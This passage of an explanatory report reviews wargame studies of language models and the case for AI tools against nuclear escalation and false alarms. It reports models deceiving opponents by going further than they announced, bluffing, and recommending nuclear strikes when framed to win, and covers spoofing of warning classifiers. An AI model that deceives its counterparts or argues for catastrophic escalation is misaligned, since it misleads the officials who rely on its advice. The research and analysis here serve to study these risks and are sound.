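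The models also misled each other. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range of the ladder, where nuclear moves begin, it went further than announced in 70% of cases. Accidents cannot account for that, since they affected at most 15% of nuclear moves. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the instructions raised the possibility, and the opponents took these accidents to be deliberate.

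### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the models were told this. The deadline hardly changed how far Claude escalated, but it greatly changed how far GPT-5.2 did.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six results and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight and won six. Its median highest move per game rose from 175 (deploying tactical weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning).

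One game against Gemini shows the change. The game would end on turn 20, and GPT-5.2's government faced overthrow if it lost. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that its opponent tended to bluff and predicted an all-out conventional effort next. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose its series of tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned them into an attack on cities.

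Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines also had some of the most frightening briefs, including the expected first strike and the threat of overthrow. He reports that in earlier rounds, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told in its brief that it had to strike first to survive. This suggests that the deadline itself made a difference, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

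A deadline would matter because a player who is behind can wait for a better chance while many turns remain, but on the last turn waiting means certain defeat. In the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

### How a game was won

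Whether that choice was sensible depends on the game's rules. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much more escalatory its action was. A side that got five points ahead won outright, and most games ended that way. If time ran out, the side with more territory won. A side could also surrender, and the game ended if both sides launched all-out attacks at once.

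The rules did not reward a settlement. If both sides withdrew to their starting positions, neither gained anything and the game went on, but if only one withdrew, it lost ground. A bargain like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis would have earned neither side a point. The briefs also discouraged settlement by attaching severe consequences to weakness or defeat, such as the loss of allies, the end of the regime or annihilation.

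One rule favoured tactical nuclear use. A threat against cities gained little territory unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon in that game, so a player who wanted the threat to have its full effect needed someone to use a smaller weapon first. Payne wanted the rule to reflect the idea that such threats are not credible until someone has crossed the nuclear threshold.

Nuclear use wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner, and a state could win with its army in ruins. The models received the balance of territory but not the scores behind the options, so they could have inferred that the more violent move usually gained ground.

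These rules make the eight unused concessions much less surprising, since a player trying to win had no reason to choose them. But the rules don't explain everything, because the models differed in how readily they escalated when rewarded for it. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the games without deadlines, even while it was losing. When it played a copy of itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond a nuclear alert. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished in 16 turns.

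### The experiments of 2024

Two earlier studies used older models and very different games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created eight fictional nations and had copies of the same model run all of them for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks and disarmament to a nuclear attack, and send any number of messages. Another model then described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident. The researchers told the models that their actions had real consequences.

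Each of five models was run ten times in each situation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, a model from Meta, did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so when GPT-3.5 controlled the nations and there was no initial incident, it launched an average of more than one nuclear attack per simulated fortnight.

All the models tended to build up their armed forces, even though they could disarm and would benefit from it in the game. Tension also rose suddenly, in ways the researchers could not predict. The fifth model, an unfinished version of GPT-4, chose nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

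In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same game, which neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues attempted. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. (The shorter conference version covers only the first 107 experts, so reported figures vary.) The teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon, then recommended a response after it killed Chinese crew members by mistake.

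GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of experts, including their discussions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were sometimes more restrained than the experts. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire on the Chinese vessels.

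The models also imitated people poorly in other ways. Their simulated experts hardly ever disagreed. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's decisions. The models became more aggressive when they wrote out a discussion before deciding.

The evidence from this study is more mixed than Payne suggests in citing it to show that LLMs were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study also provides no direct evidence about nuclear weapons, because the list of actions did not include them.

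Language models have changed a lot since 2024. The older ones often gave thin or erratic reasons, whereas Payne's tracked an opponent's record over many turns, made forecasts and practised deception. But the jump from Rivera's fractions of a percent to Payne's 95% doesn't show that models are becoming more dangerous, because Rivera's figure is a share of actions and Payne's is a share of games. Rivera's nations could also trade and form partnerships with seven others, while Payne's players had one enemy and could gain only at its expense.

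### Why do the models escalate?

One common explanation is that models learn from texts full of threats. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models pick up this bias. Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear crises with wargames, develop the idea in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They point out that the classics of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and that little has been written on how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them.

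This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts and running the games again. The nearest thing to such a test is *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which gave nine models the same one-move game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. In a version where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims, so a model reasoning in Japanese draws on different associations.

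However, five of the nine models launched in most runs, and the language made almost no difference to them. All nine presumably learned from many of the same books and websites, so training texts may explain why models so readily produce arguments for escalation, but not why only some models act on them.

The framing of the game has better evidence behind it as an explanation. In Touchent's game, which is an extreme case, the model advises a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a state that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. The instructions say that the leadership expects to win, and they never mention civilians. A launch guarantees victory. GPT-5.2, which lost games to the other players in Payne's study through restraint, launched in every English run of Touchent's game, even when its side was comfortably ahead and would have won anyway.

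How a researcher frames the question also affects how models respond. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when he presented the decision as a move in a board game. Framing is only part of the explanation, because some models launched nuclear attacks in Rivera's simulations even though these had no winner. The descriptions of the nations did, however, include rivalries and territorial ambitions.

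A third possible influence is training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. This training seems to favour restraint. Stanford HAI, a research institute, stressed in a brief on Rivera's study that the most escalatory model, the unfinished GPT-4, was the only one without it. The finished GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon. However, the unfinished model had not been trained to follow instructions either, so some of its attacks may have been closer to random than aggressive. GPT-3.5 also used nuclear weapons, even though it had been trained from human feedback.

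Payne thinks that such feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the threat of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. Even then, its plans spared cities and stopped short of all-out war. He admits that he can't prove this explanation without access to OpenAI's training data. Panda and Reddie misdescribe his hypothesis as a claim that human feedback makes models eager to escalate. If that were true, developers would have to replace this training, whereas on Payne's account they would need to make it hold up better under pressure.

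Finally, the models may not grasp what is at stake. Payne observes that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that a model has no such fear. Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools, with little sign of horror. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research on early wargames, long before LLMs, which found that nuclear use increased when the American military replaced human players with computer models.

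Touchent found some evidence that a model shows more restraint when moral considerations come up. He looked at 30 English runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning. It launched once in the 13 runs where its reasoning included words about morality or human suffering, and 11 times in the other 17. This does not show that the words caused the restraint, since the model may have produced both together. The result suggests that the model can describe the human cost but often doesn't when its instructions are only about winning.

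It is also hard to distinguish a model that doesn't understand nuclear war from one that understands it is playing a game. A person who destroys a city in a board game has not shown a disregard for human life. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by not mentioning that the nations were simulated, but a model might still have recognised that the situation was artificial.

Of these explanations, the framing of the game accounts for most of the results, because changing it made the same model behave very differently. Human feedback is a reasonable explanation for some of the differences between models. The other two explanations are harder to test and may overlap, because a model whose training text about nuclear weapons was mostly strategic theory would tend to discuss the weapons without mentioning the dead.

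### Do these games tell us anything about people?

Panda and Reddie make a more basic objection, that treating games between LLMs as wargames is a "category error". A wargame exists to study human judgement under pressure. Players' careers, institutions and tolerance for risk shape their decisions, and much of the value comes from asking them afterwards why they acted as they did. Games between models produce data about models, from which a government cannot learn how a crisis between human leaders would unfold.

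Payne agrees with part of this. He says that the scenarios are deliberately artificial, that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence, and that newer versions of the models may behave differently. But he expects more from simulations than Panda and Reddie do. He believes models could help test theories of deterrence by playing thousands of games, provided researchers first establish where machine reasoning matches human reasoning and where it differs.

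No humans played in Payne's tournament, so we can't know how many of them would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. People playing to win a game in which only territory counts might also have used them often. Payne contrasts his models with the human taboo on nuclear use, which has held since 1945, but that compares behaviour in a game with behaviour in real life. He also notes that the taboo may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet tested it to breaking point.

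Lamparth's study is the best available test of whether models can substitute for people, and its results support Panda and Reddie. A model that gives the same advice for a team of pacifists as for a team of sociopaths is of little use for studying how different leaders behave. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with real players to find out.

The objection is much weaker if a government wants to know how an AI adviser would behave, because it then needs data about models. Panda and Reddie accept that the games can reveal something about the models, and they want LLMs to support human wargames by writing scenarios and analysing transcripts.

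### What can be inferred about an AI adviser

As players, Payne's models had to choose one action each turn, which the game carried out. An adviser might instead set out several options with their risks, and the leader could ignore all of them. A leader also has aims that no score measures, such as keeping the country's cities intact. Lamparth's and Touchent's models were closer to advisers because the researchers asked them to recommend a course of action, but they had no leader to question them.

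Even so, some conclusions carry over. A model can make a fluent case for using nuclear weapons if its instructions describe a situation where every other option leads to defeat, and real leaders might describe a crisis that way. An aide who asks a model how to avoid losing by Friday may get a more dangerous answer than one who asks how to end the confrontation, and neither may realise how much the wording mattered. Even a seemingly harmless instruction can change the result. When Touchent added a line to the English prompt telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, the model's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% in the version where it was already winning.

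Restraint in one test is therefore poor evidence of restraint in another. An official who had seen GPT-5.2 play only without deadlines would have judged it the safest of the three models. The choice of supplier also matters, because different models could give two governments quite different advice about the same events.

A warning in a model's answer is also a weak safeguard. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and on the same turn threatened the enemy's cities. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's pattern of bluffing might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted restraint. A reader of these caveats could easily assume the advice had accounted for the danger.

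The experiments cannot show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, because the rate depends heavily on the rules. Payne's 95% applies only to his game. The experiments also do not show that a model would give worse advice than a human. Human advisers recommend escalation too, as Kennedy's did when they proposed air strikes on Cuba, and nobody has put experts and current models through the same nuclear scenario. Finally, the experiments do not show whether a leader would follow a model's advice. Research on automation bias suggests that some would, but it covers quick judgements about images and aircraft, and a president deciding on nuclear war would probably be more sceptical.

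The tested models are out of date. The version of Claude in Payne's tournament dates from May 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since he published. Newer models are not reliably more restrained. GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack in Rivera's simulations, while the older GPT-3.5 did. But GPT-5.2, which is newer than both, launched every time Touchent asked it in English.

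## What is the argument for investing now in algorithms that prevent nuclear war?

A government could respond to results like Payne's by keeping language models out of nuclear crises. It could also pay for software designed to make such crises rarer or easier to end, and start before the next one. The argument for paying now has five premises:

1. Armed forces will use AI in crises, whatever critics say.
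2. AI built for speed, for targeting or for general use will not favour restraint by itself.
3. Purpose-built tools can reduce some causes of nuclear crises, such as false alarms, misread intentions and slow communication.
4. Good data, thorough testing and users' trust take years to build, so the work has to start before a crisis.
5. The gain is larger than the added risk, and the money would not do more good elsewhere.

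The first four are empirical, so evidence could count against them. The last is partly a value judgement, because a government has to decide how much risk of a new kind of accident it will accept to have fewer of the old kind.

The prediction that armed forces will use AI anyway matters because it determines what a tool built to prevent nuclear war has to improve on. If the prediction is right, the tool only has to be better than software designed for something else. Otherwise, it has to be better than trained officers working without AI, which is much harder to show.

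### Who wants to invest, and in what

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this complete form. Its supporters make parts of it and want different things.

*Humans should teach AI how to avoid nuclear war* (2024), by Cameron Vega and Eliana Johns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has the title that comes closest to this argument, but most of the article is a warning. Vega and Johns argue that planners who lean on AI may lose their own skills, and that a model trained on old calculations may underestimate the damage nuclear weapons do, because planners have long underestimated it. They write only near the end that AI "could still potentially provide a means of sober calculation" when people are rushed or confused, provided that the data are accurate, the analysis is done in good faith and users know the system's limits. They call for training and openness but do not propose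 a spending programme.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which scientists from the first atomic bomb project founded in 1945, comes closer to one. On 10 February 2026 it gathered more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, funded the event. The FAS report that followed in March, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), suggests that the American government first experiment with AI where a failure would do limited damage. Its examples are maintenance, logistics, finding software vulnerabilities, spotting anomalies, sorting satellite images and helping to verify treaties. It also proposes a special testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems.

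FAS calls its near-term agenda "no-regrets steps", but the workshop participants did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. FAS offers the options for discussion and does not claim that any participant endorses them. Johns also works for FAS and contributed to the workshop, so the article and the workshop are not entirely independent.

Other advocates propose specific uses. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use language models to estimate how an adversary would react to American moves. Peters (2026) writes in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that if models can predict this better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". Leo Keay similarly argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, that refusing to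 use AI to explore how crises escalate would itself be a risk, since strategists otherwise have only a handful of historical crises and small wargames to learn from. Messmer, at the British institute Chatham House, sees promise in AI for early warning and checking treaty compliance, provided governments understand the dangers better.

The European Leadership Network, a group that works on European security, urges governments and foundations to invest now in experimental wargames with people and machines, while the results can still shape policy. Lena Slachmuijlder, who works on technology and peacebuilding, wants funding for open-source tools that warn of wars in general. In *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?*, Slachmuijlder also calls for more trials "to build an evidence base", which implies that the existing evidence is thin.

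### Will armed forces use AI in crises anyway?

Militaries already use AI in war, as the American campaign against Iran showed, and they are buying much more. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and secure data centres in the 2027 fiscal year, as it hurries to bring commercial AI models into battle management and threat analysis. China is putting AI into warship management, threat evaluation, and uncrewed systems for surveillance and attack, and has declined to say where it will set limits, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, which draws on SIPRI's research.

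AI Frontiers objects that most military AI does support work such as medicine and logistics. But AI also helps produce the intelligence, target lists and forecasts that leaders rely on in a crisis.

"Whatever critics say" is too strong, however. Critics helped make human control of nuclear launch a stated policy in several countries, though they have not stopped AI from spreading through the rest of the armed forces. The prediction would be wrong if nuclear powers went through a serious confrontation without using AI for planning or intelligence, or if they agreed not to use it there and visibly complied, but neither has happened.

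The prediction could also be self-fulfilling. If specialists tell every government that its rivals are bound to use AI in a crisis, each government has a reason to buy it first. The FAS report notes that the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 already treats adoption as a race. An advocate can answer that a small prevention programme would hardly speed up a race that already costs tens of billions of dollars a year.

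The answer that AI is coming anyway is convincing for conventional forces. It is less convincing for nuclear command, where a bad tool could do most harm, because Scharre and Depp found that the Pentagon was giving AI a low priority there. A programme presented as nuclear safety might itself bring language models into the nuclear command network.

### Would ordinary military AI favour restraint?

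One panellist at the FAS workshop argued that delay can be useful in a nuclear confrontation, because diplomacy through human channels is slow and gives both sides time to hold back. Military AI is usually meant to act sooner than the enemy. SIPRI (2025) warns that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can follow may bias a leader toward acting rather than not acting.

General-purpose models are a separate problem, as Payne's games showed. Another team, writing in War on the Rocks, expected similar results but did not get them. When the models playing each country set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle a long-standing dispute on its own terms.

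These games suggest, more narrowly, that a general-purpose model may start out restrained but that an instruction to win can remove that restraint. Armed forces do give their staffs such objectives. Vega and Johns describe how a planning system might go wrong in the same way. If it simply adds up costs and benefits, it could count a nuclear war as a victory when the benefits exceed the costs by one point, even if the country barely survives.

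If the wording of the objective causes much of the trouble, better instructions and a rule about who may write them might achieve part of what a specially built system would, and more cheaply. The case for building such a system would be weaker still if ordinary models stayed restrained across many different scenarios, including ones in which their side was losing.

### Which causes of a crisis could a tool reduce?

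A tool can only help with a crisis that arises at least partly from error. In a paper for the FAS workshop, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment attributes some of the nuclear age's most dangerous moments, including the Cuban missile crisis, to misperception, psychology, poor communication, bad incentives and organisational failings. Software might correct some misperceptions and speed up some messages, but it cannot give a leader a reason to compromise, and it would do little about a government that knowingly chose to escalate. The potential gain is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much of the danger of nuclear war comes from mistakes rather than deliberate choices.

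Advocates most often cite early warning as an example. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that recognizing a launch more quickly could give leaders time for slow, deliberate thought, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2 thinking, instead of snap judgement. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, wrote the other paper for the FAS workshop. He thinks the risk of a false alarm caused by AI is probably modest compared with the risk in the present system, which is already heavily automated.

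Long makes the right comparison, since a warning tool does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. But he gives no error rates for either system. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether AI will make nuclear crises more or less stable.

A faster warning system would not necessarily give the president more time to decide. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, points out that the Pentagon wants faster processing to gain "decision advantage" over an enemy. Unless procedures reserve the extra minutes for checking and discussion, commanders may use them to respond sooner. Trials could therefore count against the tools if they showed that the tools make as many errors as existing staff, or that the time saved only leads to earlier decisions.

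### Why start before a crisis?

A government could hardly arrange adequate testing of these algorithms in the middle of a confrontation. The tests that armed forces normally apply to software are unlikely to be enough. Participants in the FAS workshop described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Testers would have to look at false alarms, deliberate deception by an enemy, cyberattack and changes in performance over time, and they would have to test the tool together with its users under realistic conditions. Much of this would happen on classified systems cut off from the internet, so developers, officers and laboratories would first need a secure way to work together.

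Trust in new technology also takes time to develop. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well, and their army probably fought worse as a result. Horowitz uses this example to illustrate the stage of too little trust that he expects AI to go through. He adds that slightly too much distrust could be useful in missile warning because it would protect against automation bias.

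An older article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, written when AI was beating professionals at Go and poker, said that much effort would be necessary before anyone could rely on machines to help avoid nuclear war. AI has improved enormously since then, but nuclear crises, unlike those games, do not offer unlimited practice with clear results. Waiting will not produce a large set of real crises to learn from, so developers will have to use simulated ones whether they begin this year or in ten years.

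Rapid progress in AI is a reason to doubt the need for haste. A model tested for five years would be badly out of date when it entered service, and a newer commercial model might perform better after a few weeks' preparation. If that happened in fair trials, it would undermine the claim that useful tools need years of work. A sensible early programme would therefore spend its money on things that outlast any one model, such as realistic test scenarios, records of past false alarms, trained evaluators and procedures for using the results, and could leave the choice of model until last.

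Long lead times are also a reason to start negotiating rules early. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* bases this argument on the decades it took to establish a stable peace after Hiroshima. It says China and Russia will probably refuse limits in the short run, but argues for negotiating anyway.

### How much do governments spend?

There appears to be no public figure for what any government spends on AI to prevent nuclear escalation. The closest American figures are for related activities. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) estimated the ten-year cost of nuclear forces at $946 billion, including the command and warning systems in the table. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) totals the latest budget request for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's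 *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a budget document for the same year, covers detecting foreign weapons programmes and verifying treaties.

| Purpose | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $98 billion | 2027 request | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |
| Autonomy, drones and supply under attack | $53.6 billion | 2027 request | DefenseScoop |
| Military AI computing | $29.5 billion | 2027 request | DefenseScoop |
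| Modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning | $79 billion | 2025–2034 | CBO |
| Detecting foreign nuclear weapons programmes | $296 million | 2027 request | Department of Energy |
| Nuclear monitoring and verification | $104 million | 2027 request | Department of Energy |
| AI to prevent nuclear escalation | No public figure | – | – |

Neither of the two smallest sums is set aside for crisis prevention. The money for monitoring and verification supports, among other things, international inspectors, checks on Iran's nuclear programme and preparations for future arms control treaties. The money for detection includes AI models that the department's laboratories will train on their own data to find foreign weapons work, but the request does not list their cost separately. The request would keep both budgets roughly level but cut the wider group of nonproliferation programmes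 by 10%, according to the Department of Energy. Most of that cut would fall on programmes that secure or remove dangerous nuclear and radioactive material.

Some relevant spending could be secret, or part of the $79 billion for command and warning. AI Frontiers reports that research on AI and nuclear war has also received millions of dollars in grants, from funders including the Pentagon, the AI company Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. It says that research is mostly about whether AI would start a nuclear war, which is different from building something to prevent one.

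Because the figure is missing, nobody outside government can compare the results with the cost or tell whether governments neglect the subject.

### Would the gain be larger than the risk?

A little arithmetic shows what an advocate has to establish. Let a be the yearly chance of a nuclear war caused by the kind of error a tool addresses, and r the share of that chance it removes. Let b be the yearly chance of war that the tool adds, through misplaced trust, hacking or a rival's reaction. The tool makes war less likely only if

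r × a > b.

If a is one in 1,000 and the tool removes a tenth of it, the tool must add less than one in 10,000 to lower the overall risk. No one could confirm this by watching the system, because the difference amounts to one war in 10,000 years. Testers can measure how often a tool raises a false alarm and how often operators catch an error planted in its output, but they have to infer the effect on the risk of war from those rates.

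The cost in dollars matters much less. One per cent of the planned spending on command, communications and early warning would be about $79 million a year. If spending that much cut the yearly chance of a nuclear war by one in a million, and such a war would kill 100 million people, it would save an average of 100 lives a year, at about $790,000 each. That would be good value by the usual standards of public safety. But if the tool raised the chance of war by the same amount, it would add an average of 100 deaths a year and would not be worth buying at any price.

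### Could other measures do more?

Several critics would rather give leaders more time by changing nuclear policy. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, wants governments to move away from plans for a prompt nuclear counterattack and to declare that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. He also proposes regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting at the Vatican adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which calls for lower alert levels and an end to launch on warning.

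Giving up launch on warning would give a president more time than faster software would. In Blair's timetable of a Russian attack, faster analysis could save part of three minutes, while a president who had given up launch on warning would not have to decide before the warheads landed. The change would require little new technology, and the United States could make it without waiting for Russia or China to agree. But the United States might then lose its silo missiles, which launch on warning was meant to prevent.

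Arms control also needs a willing partner. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kimball writes that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since. Limits on hypersonic weapons, the alternative AI Frontiers prefers, face the same obstacle.

So these measures compete with software mostly for leaders' attention, not for money. A government might use an improved warning system as an excuse to keep launch on warning, though it need not. The Vatican declaration calls for both disarmament and practical steps in the meantime, including better crisis communications and "fail-safe reviews", in which a state checks its own nuclear forces for ways that someone could seize or manipulate them.

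Horowitz expects states that are confident they could retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. Money spent making submarines, mobile missiles and communications harder to destroy might therefore prevent reckless automation more effectively than money spent building a cautious algorithm, although some of those measures could also alarm an opponent.

### A map of escalation can guide an attack

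Peters imagines American planners asking an AI model how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might answer that there was a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. These numbers are invented, but they show how planners could disagree about what to do with the same forecast. One might call off the attack because of the 12% chance of nuclear war, while another might go ahead because there was an 88% chance of avoiding it.

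Peters would also use the model to estimate which nuclear strike was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear reply. He wants to keep a war limited, but a government could use the same estimates for coercion if it believed it knew exactly how far it could push an opponent. Precise percentages would also make it seem that someone knew how China would decide, when nobody does, because there are no past Chinese responses to such attacks for a model to learn from.

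Keay's simulations raise similar concerns. He gives a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs each scenario hundreds of times. A side tends to use nuclear weapons when it is about to lose a regional war, and their use usually stays limited and rarely brings a clear victory. Keay says he saw the same threshold for first use in his tabletop exercises with people, but this agreement is weaker evidence because he had built lessons from such exercises into the simulations. The finding that nuclear use usually stays limited could also make it seem more acceptable, although Keay calls limited nuclear war dangerous and fragile.

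The advocates' best reply is that human planners already make these judgements, using less evidence and relying on assumptions that are harder to see. Peters mainly worries that the United States could cross a Chinese red line without knowing it, and a map of red lines would help to avoid that. This is a fair defence of the research, but a government might still use the results for purposes other than restraint.

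A government could choose tools that are harder to misuse, such as a program that detects a faulty sensor. But safer tools are often less useful. Long rates maintenance and logistics among the least risky uses of AI in nuclear forces, but they are probably also among the least relevant to a crisis. Predictive maintenance helps deterrence by keeping missiles working, but it does nothing to correct a leader who has misread an opponent.

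### Would a rival believe that the tool is defensive?

Software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data to rule out a false alarm could also help to find an enemy's mobile missiles. The rival would see the new sensors and data centres but could not inspect the code, so it might fear for its deterrent, as Lohn and Geist warned. The tool would then have helped to cause the kind of crisis it was meant to prevent. This reaction belongs in b in the arithmetic above, so testing the software alone would not reveal it.

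Governments could lower this risk by telling each other what their systems do. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. It would give rivals a forum for sharing information about these systems, but it would not let them verify what a secret program could do. They would therefore probably find it easiest to accept tools that they run together or that anyone can examine.

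### Would investment make nuclear AI respectable?

For people who want to abolish nuclear weapons, a programme of "safe" nuclear AI is a step in the wrong direction. Parke (2023), who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, warned that the race to apply AI to nuclear weapons systems could make nuclear war more likely. Public funding for better versions of this AI could make the race look like responsible policy and give companies and military offices a reason to defend it.

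Long's paper shows how acceptance might grow, although he does not offer this as an objection. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, called the Black Book. An official could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. The next version might offer information that the president seemed to want but had not asked for, and a later one might recommend what to do. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk. A government that approved the tablet might end up giving the president an AI adviser without ever separately deciding to.

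To prevent this kind of drift, FAS proposes that a tool approved for a supporting task should need a new review, new tests and new permission before anyone uses it closer to a decision. The rule would work only if officials were willing to refuse permission for a tool that its users already liked.

Advocates can also reply that AI is already part of the warning system and that withholding money for testing will not remove it. Even the Vatican declaration calls for a treaty against only the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, which leaves room for uses that governments can show to be careful. The reply is strongest for testing software already in service, and for wargames and treaty verification, which do not require a connection to the launch system. It is weakest for a new AI adviser to the president, because the investment would create the dependence on AI that it is meant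 to make safe.

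## Could AI make warnings of attack and forecasts of crises more reliable?

Missile-warning software helps officers decide within minutes whether an attack is under way. Conflict forecasts estimate whether a dispute will turn violent in the coming weeks or months. AI is improving at parts of both tasks. But developers have plenty of data on missile launches and small wars and none on a nuclear attack by one nuclear power on another, so good results on that data may not show how well a system would detect or predict such an attack.

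### What a classifier could do in the first minutes

A warning satellite records a heat source's brightness and movement, and a radar measures an object's position and speed. Developers can train a classifier on past tracks labelled as missiles, aircraft, sunlight or noise. Northrop Grumman's classifier for the Space Force uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify it, according to Agahi.

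According to Agahi, software could also compare the heat pattern of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and it could learn a sensor's normal readings and flag unusual ones, which may come from broken equipment. Such a check might have exposed the faulty chip of 1980 sooner.

Engineers can keep satellite and radar assessments separate and let an officer compare them, or they can merge the data, which is known as fusion, in one model that returns a single score. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese early warning, note that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, speeds up detection and keeps the system working if a sensor fails.

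Messmer hopes that AI in early warning will give leaders more time to decide. By Blair's timetable, there is little time to gain in a real attack on the United States. AI could help more with false alarms, because a crew that finds the fault in the second minute does not have to call the president.

### No attacks to learn from

Developers can train a classifier to recognise a rocket launch because missile tests and space launches provide many examples. Whether the launch is an attack depends on the political and military situation, and Agahi warns that AI may not understand that situation. Developers have to simulate the attacks they train on, and the simulations will reflect their beliefs about how an enemy would start a war, like Petrov's assumption that it would begin with a massive strike.

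As Messmer points out, peacetime data also differ from crisis data. In a confrontation, air forces fly more, missile units leave their bases, and an enemy may jam or attack radars. A classifier that made few mistakes in ten years of peace could therefore make many more in a crisis, when its output matters most.

An enemy may also try to deceive the software by making a real attack resemble the tracks that the classifier discards, or by putting false data into the network so that a harmless object looks like a missile. Faking an attack makes most sense for a third party that wants to start a war between two others. Shanahan warns that an adversary could also fabricate recordings of leaders or spread tailored disinformation to distort the signs that analysts watch for. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants a tool that merges intelligence reports with sensor data, and such a tool could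 allow this material to affect missile warning directly.

### How much should one alarm change anyone's mind?

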